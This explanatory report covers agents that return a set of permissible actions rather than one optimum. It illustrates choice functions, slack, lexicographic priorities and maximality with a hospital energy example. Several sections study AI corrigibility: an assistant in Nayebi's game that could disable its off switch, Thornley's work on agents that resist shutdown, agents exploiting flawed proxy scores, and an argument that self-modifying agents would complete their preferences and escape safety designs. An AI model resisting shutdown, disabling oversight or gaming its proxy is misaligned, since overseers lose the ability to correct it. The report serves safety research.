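# Returning a set of permissible actions instead of a single optimum

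## What does it mean to return a set of permissible actions?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a person, program or machine that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. The textbook agent gives every available action a number, usually its expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and then takes the action with the highest number. Another kind of agent returns every action that its priorities don't rule out and leaves a different process to take one of them. The returned actions are called the permissible set.

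The priorities can be a single target or several objectives in strict order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that always ranks its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) above any user request.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cut its electricity bill by at least 10 percent. The agent has 10,000 candidate plans and can predict the bill under each. One hundred of them meet the target, and the one with the lowest bill switches off the ventilation in an occupied ward. That plan is one of five harmful plans among the 10,000. The other four, such as unplugging a refrigerator full of vaccines, save too little to meet the target. The agent has data about bills but not about harm.

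An agent built to minimize the bill chooses the ventilation plan, while an agent whose only priority is meeting the 10 percent target returns a hundred plans, including the ventilation plan, without choosing among them.

### Choice functions

The minimizing agent's output is one action. The output of the other agent is a set, and the mathematical object that describes it is a choice function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, defines this as a function C that takes any set B of alternatives and delivers the members of B that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. It has to meet two conditions:

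- C(B) is a subset of B, so the function never returns an option that was not on offer.
- If B is not empty, C(B) is not empty either.

In the hospital example, B is the 10,000 plans and C(B) is the hundred. The encyclopedia calls the members of C(B) "chosen" for brevity, which can mislead because nobody has chosen among them yet.

An optimizer also has a choice function. Its rule, "keep every option that scores at least as high as all the others", meets both conditions for any finite list of scored options. It returns a single option unless several tie for the top score.

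A designer has to take steps to ensure that the set is not empty. If no plan saved 10 percent, an agent with that hard target would have nothing to return unless it had a fallback, such as leaving the hospital as it is or reporting that the target is out of reach. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) leaves the condition that the set not be empty out of the definition and treats it as a separate assumption, "decisiveness", so that he can ask which preferences satisfy it.

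In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), the philosopher Seamus Bradley adds a stability requirement, C(C(B)) = C(B), which means that applying the function a second time changes nothing. The 10 percent target satisfies it, because the hundred plans that meet the target still meet it when the function is applied again. The rule "keep the cheapest 1 percent of plans" violates it. Applied to the 10,000 plans, this rule returns the same hundred as the target, but applied again to those hundred, it returns only one plan, which switches off the ventilation.

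Many theorists also want the sets from different menus to fit together. The best-known condition of this sort, contraction consistency, requires that an option which is permissible on a long menu stay permissible on any shorter menu that still contains it. Seamus Bradley's illustration is a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. That seems odd. But the condition has counterexamples, and the Stanford entry describes a related one. A visitor would stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, and yet leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The longer menu told the visitor something about the friend. (This case breaks the condition because going home was permissible on the long menu and is not on the short one.)

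Seamus Bradley distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of what it means for an option to be in the set C(B). On the strong reading, all the options in the set are equally the best, and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On the weak reading, the options outside the set have a flaw that the options inside lack. A "vegetarian choice function" that removes every dish containing meat from a menu is weak in this sense, since some of the remaining dishes may be much better than others. The hospital's list of a hundred plans should be read in the weak sense, because being on the list shows only that a plan saves enough electricity. A manager who read the list in the strong sense would treat all hundred plans as recommendations, including one that would endanger patients.

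### What an agent may do, must do and does

A choice function C describes which options in a set B an agent may choose. Richard Bradley distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choice the agent actually makes. If C(B) has one member, that option is both permitted and mandatory, and an agent that acts on its preferences will choose it. If C(B) has a hundred members, each is permitted and none is mandatory, but the agent still chooses only one.

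So preferences explain less than people tend to assume. Suppose the hospital dims its corridor lights at night, though lowering the temperature of its hot water would also have met the target. The target explains why the hospital did not adopt any of the 9,900 plans that save too little, but not why it chose the lights over the water, since both plans meet it. Richard Bradley argues that explaining that choice requires something other than preference, such as how somebody framed the problem, which option was most salient, or what the local conventions are. For a program, the explanation may just be the order in which it stored the plans.

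Preferences are also harder to infer from behaviour when they can permit more than one action. If someone takes a banana when an apple was also available, an observer can conclude that the person's preferences allowed the banana, but not that they excluded the apple. Economists often infer that people have complete preferences (that for any two options a person either prefers one or holds them equally good) from the fact that people always choose something when they have to. Richard Bradley calls this inference "clearly illegitimate" if preferences can permit more than one choice. An engineer reading an AI agent's log faces the same problem. A thousand identical decisions could come from an agent that ranks one plan above all others, but they fit equally well with an agent that permits a hundred plans and has a line of code that takes the first.

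### Indifference and preferential gaps

Two options can both be permissible because the agent is indifferent between them, meaning it considers them exactly equally good. They can also both be permissible because the agent has a preferential gap, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. A single choice between the options looks the same in either case. We can tell the cases apart by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent then prefers it.

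Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* defines indifference and preferential gaps for artificial agents in terms of behaviour, as part of a proposal for agents that do not resist being switched off. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The lack of preference is indifference if every improvement or worsening of either option, however small, would produce a preference. It is a preferential gap if some improvement or worsening would not. For example, people are indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, because adding a bill to either one would make them prefer it. There is probably a preferential gap between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, at suitable salaries, because few people who are torn between the two would be swayed by one extra dollar of salary.

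*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) explains the reasoning behind the test with another example. Your mother is in a valley about to flood, and your father is on a slope below an avalanche. You can save only one, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. If your mother dies, you would rather have the counselling than not.

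1. Assume that saving your father and saving your mother are equally good.
2. Saving your father and receiving counselling is better than saving your father without it.
3. So saving your father and receiving counselling is better than saving your mother, and you are rationally required to save him.

At least some people find the conclusion very hard to accept. The second step is hard to deny, so we have to reject the assumption of equality. Bales and his co-authors make the same point with a low-stakes choice between a picnic and bowling, where a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic does not oblige anybody to go bowling.

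A sceptic can reply that such people are only unsure, because one option is in fact better or the two are equal, and the chooser cannot judge their values finely enough for a dollar or a tram fare to make a difference. This may well be right about some of the cases. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* lists limited access to one's own preferences as one source of incompleteness, alongside goods that are good in ways that do not fully compare. But uncertainty is a poor explanation when the chooser knows the options well. A person can know exactly what pistachio, mint, and mint with chocolate chips taste like, prefer the chips to plain mint, and still have no preference between pistachio and either of the mints. The dispute also matters less for designing an artificial agent than for human psychology, since Thornley's definitions concern only what the agent would choose.

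The difference also affects the sets that an agent returns. In *Pick the sugar*, the chooser has a gap between a scuba holiday and a safari, and both are permissible. If the same safari with $50 of spending money is added as a third option, the plain safari is no longer permissible, because a better option is available, but the scuba holiday remains permissible. If the chooser had been indifferent between the two original holidays, the safari with $50 would have beaten both and been the only permissible option.

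In the hospital example, an agent whose only priority is the 10 percent target is indifferent between the hundred plans, because a plan that saves 14 percent meets the target no better than one that saves 11. This indifference is fragile. If a programmer added a second, weaker objective of preferring a lower bill, other things equal, the tie would break and the set would shrink to the cheapest plan, which is the ventilation plan. If the agent instead had gaps between different kinds of plan (lighting, heating, ventilation), the same objective would remove only the more expensive plans of each kind. Several options would remain, including the dangerous ventilation plan.

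### Proposers, selectors and picking

After an agent computes and returns a permissible set, some process has to pick one action from it. This report calls the agent the proposer and the process the selector. Several things can serve as a selector.

- A person can read the options and take one, using whatever criteria seem relevant.
- A random draw can give every option a chance, usually an equal one.
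- A fixed rule, such as "first on the list" or "lowest cost", can settle the matter the same way each time.
- A second model can evaluate the options and return the one it ranks highest.
- An accident of the software, such as the order in which a database returns its rows, can do the job without anyone having decided that it should.

Any rule that settles which permitted action the system takes is a tie-breaking rule, whether or not anybody intended it.

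Philosophers use the word "picking" for selecting an option when no reason favours it over another. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the term in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). As Cass Sunstein summarizes the paper in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical and we take something anyway. In a 1984–85 yearbook report from her stay at a Berlin research institute, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of seemingly identical candies from which you may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one.

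Picking need not be random. *Pick the sugar* mentions a shopper who takes a particular can of soup because removing it leaves the display symmetrical. That is hardly a reason to prefer the can, but a shopper with this habit would take cans in a quite predictable order. Seamus Bradley also argues that picking falls outside the scope of rationality only when the options are equally good. Across a preferential gap, some ways of picking are more rational than others, because a careless series of picks can leave the agent worse off than necessary.

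Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, treats picking as one of four things an agent can do when its reasons fail to single out an option. The others are randomizing, deferring and judging. This list resembles the list of selectors above, but Stone's agent has no further reasons to draw on, whereas a selector may have many that the proposer lacked. A nurse from the ward, for example, has reasons to prefer some of the hundred plans that the bill-cutting agent treats as interchangeable.

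Whether an agent has a preference therefore depends on what we count as part of the agent. Suppose a proposer has no preference among the hundred plans, and a selector always picks the cheapest, which is the ventilation plan. Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so by his definition the combined system prefers the ventilation plan to each of the others.

### Why anyone would build an agent this way

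Designers have three hopes for this arrangement. One is that an agent that needs only a sufficient saving will be less likely to exploit flaws in its score. An agent almost always works with a proxy, a measurable quantity that only approximates what its designers want. The hospital wants to spend less while still caring for its patients, but the agent scores plans only by their predicted bills. An agent that must minimize the bill will find the ventilation plan wherever it is among the 10,000, because the proxy omits what makes that plan bad.

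Returning a set also lets people use information the agent lacks. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a learning algorithm for medical treatment that produces a set-valued policy, a rule that gives a non-empty set of allowed actions for every state, here the patient's condition. The set contains treatments that are nearly as good as the best one, counting both their immediate effects and what follows over the rest of the patient's care. The clinician and the patient then choose among them, and can consider things the algorithm's reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's preferences. Tang and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments and on a real clinical task, and report that it found meaningful groups of near-equivalent actions. In the hospital example, an engineer could similarly choose from the list using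 knowledge of which wards are occupied.

The remaining hope is that returning a set lets people make the final choice, a reason that would have some force even if nobody knew more than the agent. A doctor who receives four treatments instead of one can choose among them without overruling the machine, and can answer for that choice afterwards. Similarly, the hospital's managers may think that they should choose between colder corridors and darker ones, however good the agent's predictions are.

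The selector determines which of these hopes a design can aim to fulfill. A random draw might reduce the pressure on the score, but it adds no knowledge and gives no one a decision to make. A second model might add knowledge about ventilation but still leave the managers with nothing to decide. A person could in principle fulfill all three hopes, provided that they read the list.

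## How does an agent decide which actions are permissible?

A proposer needs a rule that turns scores into a set. If Q(a) is the score of action a, the optimizer's rule returns:

- {a : Q(a) = max Q}

When scores are real numbers, such as predicted electricity bills, this set nearly always has one member, because two plans rarely produce exactly the same bill. Exact ties are common only when the scores are coarse, as with the hospital's 10 percent target, which a plan either meets or misses.

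### Thresholds and slack

Designers who want several actions from fine-grained scores can use a fixed threshold t or a slack η:

- Threshold: {a : Q(a) ≥ t}
- Slack: {a : max Q − Q(a) ≤ η}

A threshold specifies how good an action must be, while slack specifies how far it may fall short of the best one available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates slack with a traveller who accepts a trip that takes up to 20 percent longer than the fastest one. The traveller could instead set a threshold of one hour. If a flood closes roads and the fastest trip takes 90 minutes, no route meets the threshold, but the slack still permits any route of up to 108 minutes.

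Designers who set a threshold therefore need to know roughly what is achievable. Designers who use slack don't, because the best action always falls within the slack. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) counts this as an advantage in route planning, where a limit that is too tight can leave the planner without a solution. But slack doesn't guarantee that the permitted actions are good in absolute terms. If all the plans are dangerous, it returns the least dangerous ones, whereas a threshold would have returned an empty set, which would have alerted the hospital to the problem.

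Errors in the scores also affect the two rules differently. Suppose every score may be off by up to e in either direction. A threshold t can then admit actions whose true score is as low as t − e. A slack η can admit actions up to η + 2e below the true best, because the agent may have underrated the best action and overrated the one it admits. For the same reason, the slack rule is certain to keep the truly best action only if η is at least 2e.

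A single large error does more damage under slack. Say that a bug in the billing model gives one useless plan a predicted saving of 90 percent, while no other plan saves more than 30. With a slack of 5 percentage points, the useless plan is the only one the agent returns. With a threshold of 10 percent it joins the hundred others, and the selector still has a chance to avoid it. (Whether accepting anything above a threshold makes an agent safe is a separate question, which comes later.)

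### Ranked priorities with slack

So far the agent has had one score. Suppose the hospital's engineers now estimate the probability that each of four shortlisted plans harms nobody.

| Plan | Safety | Savings (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dim the corridor lights | 0.99 | 10 |
| Lower the hot water temperature | 0.98 | 12 |
| Lower the heating at night | 0.98 | 19 |
| Switch off the ward ventilation | 0.70 | 30 |

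The hospital cares more about safety than savings, so it can rank safety first. A strict ranking like this is called "lexicographic" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. This ranking leaves only the lighting plan. Heating saves almost twice as much and is only 0.01 less safe, but savings don't count because no other plan ties with lighting on safety. Real-valued scores rarely tie, so a strict ranking without slack is in practice hard to distinguish from having only the first priority.

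Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, considered strict rankings too rigid for this reason, since they rule out a large cost reduction in return for a minimal risk. Their remedy is to give each priority its own slack. Let A₁ be the set of all actions. Priority i then keeps

- Aᵢ₊₁ = {a in Aᵢ : max Qᵢ − Qᵢ(a) ≤ ηᵢ}

where the maximum is over the actions still in Aᵢ, and it passes this smaller set down to priority i + 1.

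In the hospital example, a safety slack of 0.02 leaves three plans: lights, hot water and heating. Hot water and heating score 0.01 below the lights on safety. Ventilation scores 0.29 below and is excluded however much it would save, because savings are compared only among the remaining plans. If the slack for savings is 8 points, a plan must be within 8 points of heating, which has the best savings score of the three at 19. Hot water is 7 points behind and stays, while the lights are 9 points behind and are excluded. The permissible set is hot water and heating.

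The order of the priorities matters as much as the slack. If savings came first with the same 8 points of slack, the best plan would be ventilation at 30. Every other plan would be at least 11 points behind, so only ventilation would remain when the safety priority was applied.

Wray and his co-authors tested their method on a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. One objective was to save time and the other to spare a tired driver. For an alert driver, time came first, with a slack of 10 seconds in the expected time to the destination, so that the planner could favour roads where the car drives itself. For a tired driver, fatigue came first. On a map of streets in Boston, the planner chose a more direct route for the alert driver and a longer, self-driven one for the tired driver. So the ranking itself can depend on the situation. (Their planner maximizes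 the last objective over whatever remains, and it uses a smaller slack at each step than for the whole trip because losses add up. Both points return in later sections.)

A weighted sum can let large savings make up for poor safety. Suppose the hospital scores each plan as 100 × safety + percentage savings. Heating wins with 117 points, ahead of the lights with 109 and ventilation with 100, which looks sensible. But a plan with a safety of 0.50 and savings of 68 percent would score 118 and win. A safety slack of 0.02 would have ruled out that plan at the first step.

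A heavy enough weight on safety can guarantee that the safer plan wins, but only if different safety scores must differ by some minimum amount. If the engineers round safety to two decimals, that minimum is 0.01. Savings can differ by at most 100 points, so any weight above 10,000 is enough. For decisions that extend over many steps, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward number can represent a person's preferences and a ranked list of utilities is necessary. Wray and colleagues constructed a case where the ranking depends on the state. Two states require weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and the other two require the reverse, so no fixed pair of weights reproduces the ranked solution.

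Designers also have to decide whether the slack applies to individual actions or to whole policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), a recent planning method, still removes individual actions, one priority after another. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same filter to whole policies, comparing their average results. Miura and colleagues favour limits on the average result, because filtering each action separately is overly strict and can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the overall slack. In their example, the upper of two routes has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower route has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, a filter on actions always forces the agent to take the upper route. A limit on the average lets it take the lower route 30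 percent of the time, which cuts the average second cost from 1 to 0.7.

That is useful if the agent is trying to save time or fuel, but less attractive if the first objective is safety. A slack of 0.02 on the hospital's average safety would permit a policy that dims the lights most of the time and switches off the ventilation in about 7 percent of cases, since 0.07 × 0.29 is roughly 0.02. The hospital can exclude the ventilation plan altogether by applying the slack to each action instead.

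To rank priorities, designers must choose an order and set one slack per priority, in that priority's own units. They do not have to set an exchange rate between safety and money, although a slack of 0.02 limits how much safety the hospital will trade away. The method is most vulnerable to errors in the top priority. If the safety model wrongly gives ventilation a score of 0.98, ventilation passes the first filter and then beats every other plan on savings. If the model wrongly gives heating 0.96, the filter removes heating, and no later priority can restore it.

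### Nayebi's ranked objectives for corrigible AI

A recent proposal applies ranked priorities to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single undivided reward can secure corrigibility across a broad class of environments, and then divides the agent's goal into five objectives, with the most important first:

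1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave people as able to shut the system down as they were before.
3. Truthfulness: send only true messages.
4. Caution: avoid changes that cannot be undone.
5. Task: do the job, for a reward between −B and B.

Nayebi starts with a one-round game. The assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, propose an action and wait, or shut itself down. If it waits, a person either approves the action or turns the assistant off.

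The ranking comes from weights α₁ to α₅, each smaller than the one before. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down, so an assistant that does not wait loses 2α₁. In return it could gain at most 2α₃ on truthfulness, which also runs from −1 to +1, α₄ on caution, which runs from −1 to 0, and 2Bα₅ on the task. Nayebi requires the loss to exceed these gains, which after halving both sides gives:

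- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

Truthfulness and caution have similar conditions. If they hold, every optimal policy in the game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible changes, and pursues the task only within those limits. Another theorem gives a weaker guarantee for games with many rounds, in which the assistant can also create other agents.

The weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all the conditions if B is 1 and the smallest side effect that counts has size 0.5. The minimum size serves the same purpose as rounding safety to two decimals in the hospital example. A side effect of size 0.1 would lower the assistant's score by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, while causing it could gain the assistant up to 2 points on the task.

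This agent ranks its priorities but does not produce a permissible set. It adds up the five weighted scores and picks the option with the highest total, with no slack and no filtering of options from one objective to the next. The lower objectives still matter because the top ones are coarse. Waiting scores +1 whatever the assistant proposes to do, so many proposals tie on deference. A designer who wanted a set could stop after the fourth objective and return every proposal with the maximum score on the first four.

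Nayebi also bounds the probability of a safety failure when the scores are wrong. In the one-round game, this probability is at most C × ε. Here ε is the planner's shortfall from the best policy plus four times the largest error in the total score, and C grows as the safety margins between the weights shrink. The example weights have margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, so C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2. If the shortfall and the largest error are both 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is 16 percent.

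Halving both errors halves the bound, so small mistakes do not lead to sudden collapse. But multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't make the agent safer, because the errors in the weighted total grow tenfold along with the margins. Designers need better measurements, as Nayebi says. Nayebi also notes that existing tests of truthfulness and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), while agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. Designers also still have to set the gaps between the weights by hand.

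### Maximality and E-admissibility

If designers cannot say which objective matters more, they can give the agent several utility functions instead of ranked priorities, and let it prefer one option to another only when the functions agree. The agent's preferences are then incomplete, because it has no preference between options that the functions rank differently.

Suppose the hospital judges three plans by the comfort of its patients and the working conditions of its staff, and declines to rank the two. The plans score A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). A rule that keeps only options at least as good as every other option on both functions returns nothing here, so designers need something more lenient. Two well-known candidates are:

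- Maximality: a is permissible unless some b has u(b) ≥ u(a) for every function u, and u(b) > u(a) for at least one.
- E-admissibility: a is permissible if there is some function u for which u(a) ≥ u(b) for every b.

Maximality permits all three plans. Neither A nor B is better than C on both counts, because A is worse for the staff and B is worse for the patients. The philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility permits A and B because each is best on one function, and rules out C because it is best on neither.

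Seamus Bradley compares the functions to members of a committee. His functions are probabilities, with a single scale of value, but the structure is the same. Under maximality, the committee rules out an option when every member prefers the same alternative to it. Under E-admissibility, each member names a favourite, and these favourites are the permissible options.

There is a good argument for removing C. If the hospital flips a coin between A and B, patients and staff each get 5 points on average, more than the 4 they get from C. But after the flip, one group has 10 and the other has 0, so a hospital that wants to spare everyone a zero may reasonably choose C. The average is the right measure of a gamble if the points are utilities in the technical sense, which already reflect attitudes to risk, but it may not be if they are raw comfort scores.

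E-admissibility can also remove options that no coin flip beats. If C were (6, 6), no flip between A and B would beat it on both functions, but E-admissibility would still remove it because it is best on neither. C would become permissible if the designers also counted weighted averages of the two functions, because on an equal average C scores 6 and the others score 5. The original C, at (4, 4), would still be removed because it scores 4 on every average, while either A or B scores at least 5. Designers who use E-admissibility therefore have to decide whether to count averages. If they do, and the agent may also randomize, maximality and E-admissibility return the same set.

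E-admissibility is also awkward because it can reject an option that it permits against each alternative alone. C is permissible in a choice with only A, where it is best for the staff, and in a choice with only B, where it is best for the patients, but not when both are present. A program that compares options two at a time can therefore apply maximality but not E-admissibility. Seamus Bradley counts this against E-admissibility and defends maximality, though only as a way to rule out bad options. He also describes a regret rule, which measures how far each option falls short of the best on each function and minimizes the largest shortfall. It returns only C, whose largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for A and for B. On the same menu, maximality permits all three options and E-admissibility permits only A and B.

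### Strong maximality

Richard Bradley proposes a stricter version of maximality for cases where an agent treats some options as equal. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a work on AI systems that accept shutdown, describes this strong maximality as a process of elimination. The agent removes every option to which it prefers another, and then every option that it considers equal to a removed one, and so on until nothing more goes. (*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* adapts the rule to series of choices, which the next section covers.)

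Richard Bradley's example is a teacher who ranks three pupils by ranges of marks.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as a draw. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and they draw in English. Bob and Carol rank equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol draw in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked against each other. Maximality keeps Ann and Carol, since nobody ranks above either. Strong maximality removes Bob because Ann ranks above him, then removes Carol because she ranks equal to Bob, and keeps only Ann.

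Whether Carol should lose her place is debatable. She loses it through a comparison with Bob, although the teacher could not say whether she or Ann was better when comparing them directly. Bradley argues that an agent that really considers two options equal should permit both or neither.

The dispute makes no difference for A, B and C. Bradley proves that the two rules agree whenever preferences are transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Preferences that come from comparing exact scores on several functions are always transitive. The rules can disagree when "equal" means "too close to tell apart".

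Strong maximality can then rule out every option. Suppose three plans have safety scores of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and an agent treats scores that differ by up to 0.02 as equal. The agent rules out 0.95 because it prefers 0.99, then rules out 0.97 because it considers it equal to 0.95, and finally rules out 0.99 because it considers it equal to 0.97. Richard Bradley proves that, for a finite set of options, the rule always returns at least one option exactly when preferences contain no loop of this kind, a condition called Suzumura consistency. Designers who use the rule have to check their judgments of equality for such loops. Ordinary slack avoids the problem because it compares every plan with the best one, so it returns 0.97 and 0.99.

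### The same four plans under different rules

The hospital could also decline to rank safety and savings, and apply maximality or E-admissibility to the four plans on its shortlist. The sets then look quite different:

| Rule | Permissible plans |
| --- | --- |
| Highest safety | Lights |
| Safety of at least 0.995 | None |
| Safety within 0.02 of the best | Lights, hot water, heating |
| Safety within 0.02, then savings within 8 points | Hot water, heating |
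| Maximality on safety and savings | Lights, heating, ventilation |
| E-admissibility on safety and savings, without averages | Lights, ventilation |

Maximality removes the hot water plan, which slack kept, because the heating plan is equally safe and saves more. But it keeps the ventilation plan, because no other plan saves as much and so none can beat it on both functions. This would be true even if the ventilation plan's safety score were 0.01. An option that is the sole best on any one function is always permissible under both maximality and E-admissibility, however badly it does on the others.

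*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) raises a similar objection to methods that return every undominated option. One such method would keep both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each does better on one objective. It also can't distinguish options that are equally good from options that are hard to compare. Seamus Bradley illustrates the first problem with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a tiny sum for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is worse for nearly every bias, but it is slightly better if the coin never lands heads, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit it.

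These rules are still useful when a capable selector makes the final choice. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded outcomes including total deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distance. They ruled out the policies that did worse than some alternative on every count that mattered, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The method's main advantage is that it needs no weights. It can let through an absurd option, but policymakers can reject one, whereas a random draw can't.

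Errors in the scores make the problem worse. If one of ten functions is faulty and greatly overrates a harmful option, that option scores highest on that function and enters the set, even if the other nine rank it last. Adding more functions doesn't prevent this, because each new function gives options another way to qualify. Under maximality, a new function can remove an option only if it breaks an exact tie.

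The hospital can avoid the worst of this by combining two rules. It first keeps the plans within 0.02 of the best safety score, which removes ventilation, and then applies maximality to the remaining three, which removes hot water. That leaves the lights and the heating, and the hospital never has to decide what would justify giving up more than 0.02 in safety. It does have to trust its safety scores, because nothing else in the combined rule excludes the ventilation plan.

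## Can an agent keep options unranked over a series of choices?

A rule such as maximality determines which options are permissible in a single decision. But most agents make many decisions in a row, and an agent that leaves options unranked can end up worse off even though every choice it made was permissible.

Suppose the hospital's agent applies maximality to these plans:

| Label | Plan | Safety | Savings (percent) |
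| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | Lower the heating at night | 0.98 | 19 |
| A | The same, with a costlier contractor | 0.98 | 18 |
| B | Dim the corridor lights | 0.99 | 10 |

The agent prefers A+ to A because A+ is equally safe and saves more. It has a preferential gap between B and each heating plan.

### The money pump

The hospital starts with A+, and two offers arrive.

1. It may swap A+ for B. Both are permissible, and the selector happens to take B.
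2. It may swap B for A. Both are again permissible, and the selector takes A.

The hospital now has A when it could have kept A+. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, it would pay a small fee to swap back, and then the series could start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that was indifferent between A+ and B would have refused the second swap, because it would consider B better than A.

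The hospital's agent wasn't forced to lose, since it could have refused either offer. Circular preferences are worse because they can force a loss. An agent that prefers heating to lights, lights to hot water, and hot water to heating will pay for every swap around the circle, because its preferences require each one. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent "unexploitable" if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it also never takes a sure loss that its preferences permit but don't require. Petersen proves that, when there is no uncertainty, an agent is unexploitable if it has Suzumura-consistent preferences and uses strong maximality, even if it never looks ahead.

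That gives the hospital only limited reassurance, because a selector that flips a fair coin at each offer will take both swaps one time in four.

The agent could refuse every swap unless it prefers the new option. This stops the losing series above, but it can also make the agent miss improvements. Suppose the hospital starts with A, can swap it for B, and can later swap B for A+. An agent following this rule refuses B and so never reaches A+.

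### The argument for completing preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell use this second kind of failure to argue that an agent with incomplete preferences gains by completing them. Wentworth had earlier held that an agent could have incomplete preferences without losing anything by it.

Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and rank the toppings differently.

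| Rank | John's order | David's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Sausage | Sausage |
| Second | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Fourth | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Worst | Cheese | Cheese |

John and David get a few random chances to swap their pizza for another, and a swap goes through only if both want it. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Their vetoes stop them from trading mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

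John and David can agree to a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can then move from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Together they now rank all five toppings, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The contract might still be unfair if one kind of offer comes up more often. Suppose John and David expect 20 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 40 to go from anchovy to pepperoni. If John always gives way and David gives way with probability one half, then on average 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net effect is 20 fewer mushroom pizzas and 20 more pepperoni, which suits them both.

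Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any system that prefers one state to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Some random way of completing its preferences will shift probability from the worse state to the better one and leave the third as likely as before. A system that can bind or modify itself therefore has a reason to complete its preferences in this way. If they are right, designers who rely on incomplete preferences for safety cannot count on those preferences staying incomplete.

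Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list its gaps. John and David must expect the same offers. They must also be oddly short-sighted, judging each swap on its own yet signing a contract for the sake of later swaps. Wentworth and Lorell suggest the foresight could come from outside, for example from a designer or a training process that shapes a short-sighted agent.

### Using an earlier plan as the tie-breaker

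In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only agents that keep their current option whenever they lack a preference. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent compares whole series of swaps. It never follows a series if another available series ends in something at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It picks arbitrarily among the rest.

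In the hospital's losing series, "swap to B, then to A" ends worse than "keep A+", so the rule excludes it. The agent may keep A+, or swap to B and stay there. In the other series, the rule excludes staying with A, because the agent could reach A+ by swapping to B first. The agent therefore accepts the first swap without any contract.

This requires the agent to foresee the offers. Thornley argued that an agent that does not foresee them does not undermine the reply, because it never learns that it missed A+ and so has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents know that offers will come but not which ones. Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. If A+ will become available with probability 0.5, and the agent would then take it with probability p, choosing B amounts to a lottery with a 0.5p chance of A+ and otherwise B. The agent can compare that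 lottery with A, and whichever it takes, it has not knowingly chosen something worse.

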